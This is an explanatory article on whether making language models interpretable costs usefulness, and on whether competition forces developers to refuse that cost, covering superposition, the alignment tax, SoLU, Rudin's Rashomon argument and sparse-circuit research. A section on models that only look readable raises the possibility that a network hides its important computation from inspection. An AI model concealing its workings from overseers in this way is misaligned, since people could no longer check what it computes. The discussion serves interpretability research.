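# Transparency at the cost of usefulness in AI models, and whether developers have to race

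## What is given up, and how it is measured

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Software picks a likely token, adds it to the passage and runs the model again. Repeating these steps produces answers, essays and computer code. ChatGPT and Claude are assistants built on such models.

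Developers cannot explain in any detail how an AI model arrives at a particular answer. Some researchers want to change this by building models whose structure people can read, and they accept that such models may be weaker, slower or more expensive than opaque ones. People disagree about how large this sacrifice would be and whether competing companies could make it.

Usefulness is what a model is worth to its users, which depends on the quality of its work, its price, its speed and how soon it is available. Transparency is how much people can find out about what a model computes and why it gives a particular output. The transparency cost is the usefulness lost, or the extra resources needed, when a model must be transparent.

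### Why language models are hard to read

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps arranged in layers. Its parameters are the numbers that determine what each layer does. A large model has many billions of them, and they stay the same for every input text. The layers turn each text into lists of intermediate numbers called activations, which differ from text to text. A neuron is roughly one position in such a list.

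Training starts with random parameters. A program runs the network on a stretch of real text, compares the prediction with the token that actually came next, and slightly adjusts each parameter to make that token more probable. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. The training loss is the average, over all tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, so a lower loss is better. A loss of 2.00 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 13.5%, and a loss of 2.02, which is 1% higher, means about 13.3%.

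Engineers choose the training procedure and the text, but the parameters that come out have no labels. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of attempts to decipher neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Anyone who holds a model can print every parameter and activation, but these are hard to interpret because many neurons, the natural units to look at, respond strongly to several concepts that have nothing obvious in common.

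A leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the effect in networks small enough to inspect completely. In one experiment, a network had to compress five features (artificial stand-ins for concepts) into a layer of two numbers and then recover all five. Two numbers describe a point on a plane, which has room for only two directions at right angles. When the features were present most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a direction each and dropped the other three. When each feature was rarely present, the network kept more of them by using directions that were not at right angles.

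This packing causes interference, because one active feature looks like slight activity in its neighbours. But rare features seldom occur together, so the interference rarely does harm, and a step that sets negative numbers to zero removes some of the rest. Networks without that step never stored the extra features. Real models have far more than two dimensions, and a space with many dimensions has room for vastly more directions at nearly right angles to each other than at exactly right angles.

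Elhage and colleagues were cautious about generalizing from toy networks to large ones. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, citing work showing that neurons can respond to unrelated concepts even when a network has enough neurons to give each concept its own. If the hypothesis is right, though, it gives a mechanistic reason to expect transparency to make networks less useful for their size. A network that must give each concept its own neuron will hold fewer concepts at the same size, or must grow to hold as many.

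### Explaining a model afterwards, or building it to be read

After-the-fact interpretability means trying to explain a model that its developers trained without regard to whether it could be understood. One widely used tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the model's activations at any one time as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Researchers have extracted millions of features from large models this way, and many are easier to interpret than neurons. With other methods, researchers look for circuits, the small parts of a network that carry out a particular behaviour.

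None of this has to change the model, so it can stay just as useful. The extra work falls on the investigators. Barez and colleagues note that the resulting explanations are often incomplete, that some extracted features play no part in causing the behaviour they seem to describe, and that most circuit methods explain only a single token, while the behaviour of interest spans many.

A model that is interpretable by design is built with constraints that help people read its internal parts. Some designs constrain the structure, for instance by fixing most of the network's connections at zero. Others force predictions to pass through a list of concepts that humans have named. Barez and colleagues reserve the phrase "interpretable-by-design" for structural constraints, but both kinds of model are meant to be readable, and both can lose accuracy. According to the survey, a model with a fixed list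 of concepts gets worse when the list leaves out something relevant, while a structurally constrained model gets worse as it has fewer connections but can recover if it is made larger. The second claim matters because it implies that developers can make up for the lost quality by using more computing power.

Transparency here is a property of the model, separate from the company's openness about its affairs. A developer can publish its safety tests, policies and even training data, and the model may still be unreadable. Releasing every parameter would give the public the same unreadable numbers the company has. A developer could also build a readable model and let nobody outside the company examine it.

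### The alignment tax

The alignment tax, sometimes called the safety tax, is the extra amount a developer must spend or give up to make a system safe or aligned (so that it acts as people intend), compared with the least demanding alternative. Transparency is one of several things a developer might pursue to make a model safe, so the usefulness lost to it is one kind of alignment tax.

An early version of the idea concerned development time. In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on AI alignment, argued that a careful project to build an advanced AI would take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever was less, than a project that cut every corner, even with the same ideas and similar computing resources. He supported this with analogies, writing that most of the cost of a rocket goes into keeping it from exploding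 and that NASA had produced almost bug-free software for some projects at 100 times the cost per line. He also listed transparency as a source of delay, because a careful team would have to build extra parts for inspecting the system and could not simply use an enormous neural network where it needed a component it could trust.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, described the field in a 2019 talk, *AI alignment landscape*. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Alignment tax* credits Christiano with distinguishing two responses to the tax. One is to get developers to accept it, by persuading them individually or helping groups of them coordinate. The other is to reduce it, by making existing methods easier to align or advancing methods that are already easier to align. A readable model that gave up less usefulness would be an example of the second.

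Machine-learning researchers later narrowed the term to something they could measure, the drop in a model's test scores after an attempt to make it safer. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at the developer Anthropic tested models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They placed about 4,600 words of invented, well-behaved conversation before each task. This typically lowered the small models' scores on language and coding tasks but made little difference to the large models' scores.

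Later results are less consistent. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) reports scores for two models at low and high alignment strength. Qwen2.5-7B's score on a school mathematics test fell from 82.22 to 65.50, while its truthfulness score rose from 56.37 to 61.05. Llama3.1-8B lost only about two points in mathematics and gained nearly seven in truthfulness. The paper calls the decline in reasoning slight, which is fair for Llama but hard to reconcile with Qwen's loss of almost 17 points. A single figure for a method's alignment tax therefore means little without the model and task it was measured on.

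The tax does not have to be positive, either. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), Jan Leike, then a leader of safety research at OpenAI, described exceptions. Human evaluators preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, to the raw GPT-3 model with 175 billion, even when the raw model was given worked examples. Alignment training had made the model easier to use, and customers valued that. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) nevertheless defines the tax as a loss, stating that safety training will "inevitably sacrifice model general performance".

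Leike divided the tax into three kinds:

- A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned model.
- A development tax is the effort and money that go into alignment, such as researchers' time, computing and payments to the people who rate answers. Leike's rough guess for InstructGPT was 5 to 20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop. Most of this does not depend on the size of the model.
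- A time-to-deployment tax is the delay before release. OpenAI needed about nine months to turn GPT-3 into an aligned product, and by 2022 it could do a similar job within three.

Leike also proposed restating a performance tax as extra computing during use. If an aligned model matches its rival only when it writes two answers and keeps the better one, it uses twice the computing, and the tax is 100%. If it needs four attempts on a tenth of all tasks and one on the rest, it uses 4 × 10% + 1 × 90% = 130% of the original computing, a tax of 30%. (The essay gave 40% for this case, and a reader of Leike on the forum LessWrong caught the slip.)

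### The forms a transparency cost can take

These distinctions give four possible disadvantages of transparency. A transparent model may perform worse than an opaque model of the same size. It may perform as well but need more computing to train. It may need more computing for each answer, which makes it more expensive or slower to use. Or it may be just as good but become available later.

A developer can often choose among these, because extra training, extra attempts or extra months can each make up for some lost quality, but they affect the budget differently. Suppose that training an opaque model costs $100 million, and that a readable equivalent needs 1.2 times the computing. The developer pays an extra $20 million once. If the readable model instead needs 1.2 times the computing for every answer, the extra cost grows with every customer. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also measures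 the safety tax partly by how complicated a technique is to implement, reasoning that developers are more likely to adopt what fits their existing way of training. A new architecture does poorly on that measure even if it is cheap to run.

### From a higher loss to a compute multiple

Researchers often report a readable model's training loss, and a loss 1% or 5% higher than an ordinary model's sounds small. A compute multiple is easier to interpret because it is how many times more computation the readable model needs to match the ordinary one.

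The conversion relies on scaling laws, the regular way in which loss falls as training grows. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the basic form as

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

Here C is the computation spent on training, A is a constant, and L∞ is a floor that no amount of computation would get below. The loss above the floor is the reducible loss, and the exponent α sets how fast it shrinks as C grows. In many experiments with language models α is small, so large increases in computation bring modest improvements. The law summarizes measurements and holds over limited ranges, but within them it can be very accurate. OpenAI predicted the final loss of GPT-4 from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of its computation.

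Suppose, for illustration, that α is 0.05, and that a readable model ends training with a reducible loss higher by a fraction d than that of an ordinary model given the same computation. Multiplying the computation by m multiplies the reducible loss by m^(−0.05). To cancel the excess, m^0.05 must equal 1 + d, and so

m = (1 + d)^(1/0.05) = (1 + d)^20

For a loss 1% higher, m is 1.01^20, or about 1.22. For a loss 5% higher, it is 1.05^20, or about 2.65. A shortfall five times as large requires about 7.5 times as much extra computation (1.65 against 0.22), because the factors compound.

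The answer depends heavily on the exponent:

| Exponent α | Loss 1% higher | Loss 5% higher | Loss 10% higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 1.39 | 5.09 | 24.0 |
| 0.05 | 1.22 | 2.65 | 6.73 |
| 0.15 | 1.07 | 1.38 | 1.89 |

All three exponents have some basis in measurement. The paper that established the subject, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), predicted an exponent of about 0.054, and *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found roughly 1/20. But Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues explain in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) that nearly all studies reporting 0.05 fitted the total loss and assumed no floor. Studies that subtract a floor find about 0.15 for the reducible part. The sum of two terms best fits their own experiments, and the term that dominates in large training runs has an exponent of about 0.03.

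The conventions conflict less than the table suggests, provided nobody mixes them. If the total loss is 3 and the floor is 2, the reducible loss is 1. A 1% increase in total loss is then 0.03, or 3% of the reducible loss, and 1.03^(1/0.15) is again about 1.22. Using 0.05 on total loss is thus a reasonable rough guide, but applying 0.15 to a percentage of total loss would greatly understate what is given up for transparency.

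The formula also assumes that the readable model improves with computation at the same rate as the ordinary one, which is harder to check. Only then does one multiple apply to models of every size. When Ferbach and colleagues compared training algorithms, the better ones lowered the whole loss curve and left its slope almost unchanged. A constraint on the structure of a model might instead flatten the slope, in which case a multiple measured on small models would understate the extra computation that large ones need. Their best algorithm reached a given loss with up to 1.4 times the efficiency of a standard one, so a readable model with a compute multiple of 1.4 would cancel out about one such advance.

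Loss is also only a stand-in for usefulness, since customers pay for finished work rather than low loss. But it can be used to compare designs that have little else in common.

How much do developers give up for transparency under each of the main proposals, and does competition force them to refuse? Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market. He added that a company with no rivals would still have reasons to avoid one, because customers pay less for a weaker model and every month of delay loses sales. A developer that turns down a readable model may therefore be responding to competition, or may simply want the extra revenue.

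## Must a readable model be a weaker one?

Superposition gives one reason to expect a transparency cost. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

1. A constraint cannot improve the best loss that a network of a given size could reach.
2. Networks reach a lower loss by packing in more concepts than they have neurons.
3. A network that people can read must do without this packing.

If all three hold, a readable network will be worse than the best unconstrained network of the same size. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has long argued that for many practical problems a readable model need not be worse. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), she reasons that many models often fit the same data about equally well, and that some of them are likely to be readable.

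### The case for a cost

The premise about constraints needs no experiment. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, let H stand for all the models that a training method may choose from, and H_I for those that people judge interpretable. Every model in H_I is also in H, so

lowest error in H ≤ lowest error in H_I

The inequality holds wherever anyone draws the line between interpretable models and the rest, so it doesn't depend on a definition of interpretability. But the sign is "less than or equal to", so the best interpretable model may perform as well as the best model overall. The inequality also compares the best models in the two sets, and training may not find either of them.

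Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied whether packing lowers the loss. They used a larger version of the toy network described earlier, with some features occurring far more often than others. By changing how strongly training shrinks the parameters, they could make the network pack many features or few. Without packing, the network leaves out the rarer features, and its loss depends on how often they occur. If there are 1,000 features, each with a frequency inversely proportional to its rank, and room for 100, the 900 left out account for about 31% of all occurrences.

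A network that packs features strongly can represent all of them, and its loss comes from interference between them. This interference is inversely proportional to the network's width, so doubling the width roughly halves the loss. Among networks of equal width, those that packed features more strongly had lower loss.

Liu and colleagues also found strong superposition in four families of openly available language models, whose loss fell with width at close to the predicted rate (the fitted exponent was 0.91, and the predicted one was 1). *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, cautions that this match does not identify the mechanism. That would require testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when researchers alter the width or the features. Other evidence is mixed. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) cites one study in which models did better when their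 neurons were less specialized for single concepts, and another in which more specialization went along with greater capacity.

The premise that readability rules out packing is the weakest of the three, because it holds only if a network must have one concept per neuron to be readable. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) left the packing in place and used a sparse autoencoder to extract many interpretable features from a small language model after training. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) found that ordinary neurons can describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do, so ordinary models may be less tangled than the argument implies. Still, after-the-fact explanations have known gaps, so nobody has yet shown how to read a densely packed network completely.

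### Anthropic's attempt to discourage packing

An experiment from 2022 shows what can happen when designers push against superposition. The standard language model, a transformer, alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and feedforward layers, which process each token separately. In a feedforward layer, each neuron's value passes through a simple function before it goes on. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual function with one they called SoLU:

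SoLU(xᵢ) = xᵢ × e^(xᵢ) / (e^(x₁) + e^(x₂) + … + e^(xₙ))

The fraction is a neuron's share of the layer's total activity, with large values weighted heavily. Four neurons with the values 4, 0, 0 and 0 stay almost unchanged, while four with the value 1 each shrink to a quarter. This suppresses concepts spread across several neurons more than concepts that occupy one, which creates an incentive during training to give concepts their own neurons.

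The neurons seemed much easier to interpret, but the models performed only as well as ordinary ones 30 to 50% smaller, and the largest models lost the most performance. Matching an ordinary model would therefore have taken very roughly 1.4 to 2 times as many parameters. The researchers doubted that companies would accept a large loss of performance, since the biggest models already cost millions of dollars to train.

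They then added a LayerNorm, a standard operation that rescales a list of numbers to a fixed spread, and the drop in performance disappeared. In models from about 10 million to 50 billion parameters, each SoLU model performed like an ordinary model between 0.95 and 1.05 times its size. Training slowed by less than 1%.

To measure readability, evaluators looked at passages that strongly activated a neuron, without knowing which kind of model it came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron and counted it as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. They judged 60 neurons from each model. The interpretable share rose from about 35% to 60% in models with up to 40 layers, but only from 33% to 42% with 64 layers. The researchers did not know why, but suggested that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which take longer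 to recognize.

There was also a sign that the packing had moved into the neurons' weak activations. When SoLU shrinks a concept that is spread over many neurons, the LayerNorm can enlarge it again, so later layers may still use it. One of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". After the LayerNorm, its weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to either word. The check was informal, and the researcher knew which examples were which, but Elhage and colleagues still took it seriously enough to warn that SoLU could create "a false sense that one understands all the features".

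The researchers later lost confidence in the readability measure as well, because a neuron can have one clear meaning when strongly active and several others when weakly active. The rise to 60% is therefore weak evidence of how much of the network people could understand.

The experiment gives some support to the view that making a model more readable weakens it, since performance fell when SoLU suppressed packing and recovered when a LayerNorm allowed packing to resume. The researchers called this evidence circumstantial. They had originally added the LayerNorm to make training work better, which may explain part of the recovery.

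### Rudin's case against a cost

The statistician Leo Breiman pointed out in 2001 that many different models can often fit a dataset with about the same error. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a killing. The Rashomon set contains every model whose loss is within a chosen distance of the best model's loss. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) introduced the Rashomon ratio, which is the fraction of all the models under consideration that belong to this set.

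Breiman still thought that accuracy generally required complexity, but Rudin argues that his own observation undermines this. She treats each model as a point in a space where nearby points make similar predictions, and assumes that every complex model has a simple one within some small distance. If the Rashomon set is large enough to contain a ball with that distance as its radius, the simple model nearest the ball's centre is also in the set, and is therefore accurate. If several separate balls fit, there are at least that many accurate simple models.

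A test on loan data shows how small the sacrifice can be. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, used records from the credit-scoring company FICO to predict whether borrowers would default:

| Model | Readable? | Accuracy on new cases |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive risk model | Yes | 73.8% |
| Additive model with 11 features | Yes | 72.3% |
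| Decision tree with 7 endpoints | Yes | about 72% |
| Boosted trees (many trees combined) | No | 72.3% |
| Eight-layer neural network | No | 72.2% |
| Random forest (many trees combined) | No | 69.7% |

FICO had released the records for a contest in explaining opaque models, and the contest's organizers assumed that no readable model would be accurate. An additive model gives points for each feature and adds them up. An algorithm found the small decision tree in 8.1 seconds. Accuracy varied by about two percentage points between splits of the data, so the order of the top five means little.

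Recidivism prediction, which estimates whether people will commit further crimes, is similar. For COMPAS, a well-known recidivism dataset, researchers have listed the 1,365 best small decision trees. Anyone choosing among them can look for one that is also fair or fits what experts know.

Both examples use tabular data, the kind found in spreadsheets. Each column, such as age or the number of recent credit inquiries, already means something to a person, so the model does not have to form its own concepts from raw data. The outcomes are also uncertain. Two people with identical records may behave differently, which limits any model's accuracy.

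Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* how noise in data favours simpler models. Noise makes results from a limited sample less reliable. Complex models then fit accidents of the sample and do worse on new cases, so analysts turn to a simpler class of models. A larger fraction of the models in that class perform about as well as the best one.

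Rudin does not extend this claim to chatbots. In a statement for US senators, *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*, she listed language generation among the tasks that benefit from very complex models. Her 2025 paper calls language a "non-noisy" problem, like recognizing a chair in a photograph, and says the Rashomon effect may be weaker for such problems.

### What would have to hold for language models

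Language is arguably noisy, since a passage seldom determines its next word. But noise favours simple models mainly when data are scarce. Dziugaite and colleagues show that restricting the choice of models no longer does much to prevent overfitting (fitting accidents of the sample) once there are far more examples than the larger set of models needs. Developers usually have enough text for language models to keep improving as they become more complex, so uncertainty about the next word would not by itself make a simple model competitive.

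Rudin's argument carries over only if there are many language models of nearly equal quality, and "nearly" has to be strict. In the loan data, differences of a percentage point are within the noise. But in language modelling, making up for a 1% higher loss can take about 1.22 times the computation, on the rough estimate given earlier. With a loose threshold, readable models would enter the Rashomon set simply because we had ignored extra computation that developers care about.

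Each good opaque model would also need a readable one that closely approximates it. Small decision trees can often approximate large ones, but there is no comparable result for readable language models. Training must then be able to find the readable model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that a model with no training signal tied to human categories will organize itself in whatever way minimizes the loss.

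There is also some evidence from outside tabular data. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey that Rudin co-wrote, reports that some readable image networks were as accurate as unconstrained ones. Such networks can explain why they labeled a bird a sparrow by comparing parts of the picture with parts of typical sparrows.

*Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to text with a design called PRISM. The last step of an ordinary language model turns a list of activations into a score for each possible token. PRISM first rewrites the list as a weighted sum of a few learned patterns, called prototypes, plus a remainder. Training pulls the prototypes towards real passages, so a person can look up the text behind each one. When a sentence about fixing something reached the words "with a little", one prototype favoured "bit" because "a little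 bit" is a common phrase, while another favoured "love" and "care".

In a model with 124 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories, adding this pull raised the loss by 0.6%, from 1.2435 to 1.2513. The prototypes' resemblance to real text rose from 0.179 to 0.987 on a measure with a maximum of 1. A stronger pull raised the loss by 2.4%, with little further gain on that measure. These figures compare versions of PRISM with one another, so they don't show whether using prototypes at all makes a model worse. In comparisons with ordinary models of matching size, up to 1.6 billion parameters, PRISM's average accuracy across a set of tests was either higher or at most 2.5 percentage points lower.

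Rudin's argument would predict this pattern of similar losses and very different readability. But only the last step became readable, and the models were small by current standards. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) surveys many designs and still treats the effect of such constraints on performance as an open question. Researchers have tested most of the designs only at small or moderate scale.

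### A constraint that helps learning

Requiring a model to be readable can improve the model that training produces, even though it cannot improve the best model available. Dziugaite and colleagues divide a model's error into two parts, the lowest error possible within the permitted set of models and the extra error from learning with limited data. Suppose the best unconstrained model has an error of 5% and limited data add 6 percentage points, for a total of 11%. If the best readable model has an error of 7% but limited data add only 2 points, the total is 9%, so the readable model is more accurate.

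People can also correct a model they understand. When Rudin's team predicted manhole fires and explosions in New York, complex methods did no better than logistic regression, a simple weighted sum. Engineers could understand the simple model, and their comments helped the team find faults in the data and improve accuracy.

Even with plentiful data, a constraint could help if it matched the real structure of the problem. A forum comment, *Insofar as you've missed reality's ontology*, suggests that such a constraint would steer training in the right direction and make a model both more readable and more capable. The alignment tax would then be negative. This is possible in principle, but people would have to discover the right structure first.

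Requiring a model to be readable can also make it harder to learn. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a short, fairly readable rule made of three lists of conditions, which applies when everything on at least one list is true. Under a standard assumption in computer science, no efficient method can always learn such a rule from examples if it must write the rule as three lists. Efficient learning becomes possible if the method may use a longer, more obscure formula with the same meaning. A good readable model can therefore exist even when no efficient method can reliably find it.

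### A larger readable model against a smaller opaque one

The inequality compares models of the same size, so a large readable model could still beat a small opaque one. A developer might build a network with enough neurons to give many more concepts a neuron of their own. *Unboxing the Black Box* describes toy experiments in which adding neurons to each layer reduced the number of neurons with several meanings but required more computation.

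A developer who can afford the larger network could also train it without the readability constraint, and the best version of that network would be at least as good as the readable one. The useful comparison is therefore between readable and opaque models that cost the same to train and run. Adding neurons also may not stop a network from packing several concepts into each one, because language contains many rare concepts and fine distinctions, and a bigger network can lower its loss slightly by fitting in more of them.

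### A model that only looks readable

The writer Gwern Branwen drew a more worrying lesson from the SoLU experiment. He suggested that any pressure to be readable might produce a network that looks simple but does its important computation where people aren't looking. The way researchers choose methods could make this worse. They favour methods that produce readable-looking models with almost no loss of performance, and a method too weak to reveal the hidden computation would appear to do the same.

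If Gwern is right, equal performance could mean that the constraint is harmless or that the network has found a way around it, and the loss alone cannot distinguish the two. One way to find out is to remove each part of the model and measure how much the loss changes. When Ley and colleagues removed the prototypes from the children's-story model, its loss rose by about 8.1, compared with 0.64 when they removed the unread remainder. The prototypes clearly contributed far more than the remainder in that last step, which counts against the strongest version of the objection.

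The remainder still mattered, because 0.64 is about half of the model's original loss of 1.25. It mattered more when explanations were simpler. Removing it added only 0.20 to the loss when up to 64 prototypes could be active at once, but 0.95 when the limit was 8, which gave the most specific explanations. The test also covered only the final step. The earlier layers, which determine which prototypes become active, kept their ordinary design, so PRISM can show that a prototype made "love" more likely but not how the model came to activate it.

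An average can also hide the problem. *A Taxonomy of Training-Time Interpretability*, a personal essay, notes that when training rewards readability without requiring it, a model's computation may be readable on easy inputs and unreadable on hard ones. Simple children's stories would be a poor test for this.

### What needs measurement

The best readable model cannot beat the best model in a larger set that includes it. Rudin claims that a readable model will be among the good ones if there are enough good models and a readable one lies near each. Both claims are true as a matter of logic, and they are compatible because the unavoidable gap in performance is very small under Rudin's conditions.

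Neither result gives the size of the gap for a language model. That depends on how much packing contributes to performance, whether people can read packed concepts without unpacking them, and whether training can find readable alternatives. Experiments have to settle these questions, and they need to report both the loss of performance and how much of the computation remains unread. Otherwise, a design whose workings are well hidden will appear to be transparent with no loss of performance.

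## Networks with most of their connections removed

Each neuron in an ordinary language model connects to thousands of others, so a full explanation of one neuron would have to cover thousands of influences. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested whether a network becomes easier to understand when each neuron has only a few dozen connections. A weight sets the strength of a connection, and a weight of zero means no connection. Nearly all weights are zero in a weight-sparse model and nonzero in a dense one. The researchers expected that a network with so few connections would have little room to spread one concept over many neurons.

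In the online note *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao distinguishes weight sparsity, in which most connections are removed, from activation sparsity, in which each neuron is active only occasionally. SoLU encouraged something close to activation sparsity. Weight sparsity guarantees that most neurons have no direct effect on one another, so there are fewer interactions to explain.

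### How the training works

The models have almost the same design as GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and they learn from Python code. Most have eight layers. Training differs from the usual procedure in one respect:

1. The program runs the model on some code and adjusts every weight as usual, including those at zero.
2. In each table of weights, it keeps the largest ones, whether positive or negative, and sets the rest to zero.
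3. It repeats both steps with more code, and keeps a smaller share of the weights as training goes on.

The model starts fully dense. The share of weights that survive falls steadily over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models, and then stays the same. Since the first step adjusts every weight, a removed connection can come back if the adjustment is large enough. Activations are mildly sparse too, with only the largest quarter passing through at each point. Making them much sparser gave worse results.

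The one part that stays dense is a table that records which tokens tend to follow each token. People can understand this table without knowing anything else about the network, and because it stores common pairs of tokens, the few remaining weights do not need to.

### Finding the circuit for a task

The researchers wrote 20 small tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of Python code. One is to continue a line with "in" if it began with "for", or with a colon if it began with "while". Another requires tracking whether a variable holds a set or a string.

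For each task, an algorithm prunes the model to the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15. At that loss, the circuit typically gives the correct token a probability of about 86%. Each node in the circuit is a single neuron or a single position in one of the lists of numbers that layers exchange, and each edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The algorithm gives each node a switch and adjusts the switches to reduce both the number of active nodes and the loss on the task. Switching a node off freezes it at its average value over the training text, so it no longer carries information about the current input.

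When the researchers instead removed only the circuit's nodes, performance on the tasks fell severely. The circuits were therefore both sufficient and necessary for the tasks, at least by this method of switching nodes off.

### How a model closes a quotation

Python programmers can put text between single or double quotation marks, but the closing mark must match the opening one. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Suppose that the code opened a piece of text with a double mark and the model must now close it:

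1. The token with the opening mark sets a number in the residual stream, a running list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. Single and double marks use different positions in the list.
2. Two neurons in the first feedforward layer read these positions. One acts as a detector and is positive for either kind of mark. The other acts as a classifier and is positive for a double mark but negative for a single one.
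3. An attention head, one unit of an attention layer, then looks back from the last token. It compares a number at the last token, the query, with a number at each earlier token, the key. It copies information, the value, mostly from the tokens whose keys match best. Here the detector supplies the key and the classifier supplies the value, so the head finds the opening mark and copies its type.
4. The copied number is positive, which makes a double closing mark more probable. A negative number would have favoured a single one.

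The query seemed to be the same for every input. To check, the researchers replaced it with a constant throughout the training text. This raised the loss by only 0.000026, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero.

The two neurons and the attention head's two channels have 41 edges in total, of which the circuit uses 9. With so few edges, the researchers thought someone could trace the circuit without knowing the task in advance. They found that some nodes, but not all, kept exactly the same meaning across all the training text.

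### Predicting how a model will fail

A second circuit, with 7 nodes and 4 edges, determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. Python marks a list with square brackets, so a list inside another list needs two closing brackets at the end. One channel is active at every opening bracket. An attention head averages this channel over all the tokens so far, which indicates how deeply the lists are nested. A second head applies a threshold to this average, and the model writes two closing brackets if the average is high enough.

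An average is an unreliable way to count because it depends on the length of the text. Suppose a nested list has 2 opening brackets among 20 tokens, an average of 0.10, and a flat list has 1 among 20, or 0.05. The threshold lies between these averages. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens without gaining opening brackets, its average also falls to 0.05, and the model should mistake it for a flat list. Unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list should cause the opposite mistake by raising the average.

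Gao and colleagues tried both and got the errors they expected. Long lists caused errors in the pruned circuit, the complete model, and dense models of similar ability. This is the best evidence in the paper that the researchers understood something real, because they chose the unusual inputs using their explanation, which could easily have turned out wrong.

The researchers tidied the diagram by hand, leaving out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons that they judged redundant and rescaling two nodes to compensate. They examined three circuits this way, spending about a day on each, and chose them because they looked simple. They only partly explained the third, which tracks a variable's type.

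### What readability costs

Pruned circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same training loss. For a model of fixed total size, removing more weights made the circuits smaller but raised the loss. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same reduced both circuit size and loss. Longer training lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

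But according to Gao and colleagues, a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of comparable ability, both to train and to run. The sparse equivalent of a model that costs $100 million to train would cost $10 billion to $100 billion, and an answer that costs one cent would cost $1 to $10. Using the rough exponent of 0.05 from earlier, a sparse model given the same computation as a dense one would have a reducible loss about 26% higher if the multiple is 100, and about 41% higher if it is 1,000.

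The team also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. More computing power alone would therefore not make arbitrarily large models readable.

### Why better hardware is unlikely to remove the cost

In principle, a network with 1 nonzero weight in 1,000 needs only a thousandth of the multiplications, but modern chips can't take full advantage of this. A GPU, the kind of chip that most developers use to train language models, gets its speed from special units that multiply blocks of neighbouring numbers at once. On Nvidia's H100, these units perform about 989 trillion operations a second, and all the other units together perform about 60 trillion. In a weight-sparse model the nonzero weights are scattered, so most of the multiplications in the fast units are by zero.

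The slower units can skip the zeros, and the researchers found them more efficient when fewer than 1% of the weights were nonzero. Some GPUs can also skip zeros in the fast units if at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, but this at most doubles the speed.

Training creates further obstacles. To decide which weights to keep, the program has to calculate an adjustment for every weight, including those it will set to zero. The optimiser, the procedure that makes the adjustments, also stores running averages for every weight, and results got worse when the team discarded most of these. Starting with a dense model adds more work but helps the final model considerably. Many neurons also become permanently inactive, so the computation spent on them is wasted.

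Gao and colleagues think that better methods could solve many of these training problems, and they admit that they prioritized quick experiments over efficient code, so the figure of 100 to 1,000 could fall. They are much more pessimistic about hardware. A chip designed for scattered weights would need wiring that could carry any weight to any arithmetic unit, which would take up space that a conventional chip uses for arithmetic. Sparse models would therefore remain less efficient than dense ones, even on chips made for them.

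Sparsity can save computation when readability is not the aim. *When Data Is Scarce* (2026) reports that, when training text is limited, sparse models at the best level of sparsity matched dense ones with about 8 to 10 times fewer arithmetic operations. But sparse models are difficult to run quickly on a GPU, which a count of operations doesn't reflect.

### What the method could still be used for

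OpenAI's researchers do not expect anyone to build leading models this way. Gao says the method has a "terrible cost" and that having to train a new model is a drawback the team accepts to get clean circuits. The paper proposes three less ambitious uses.

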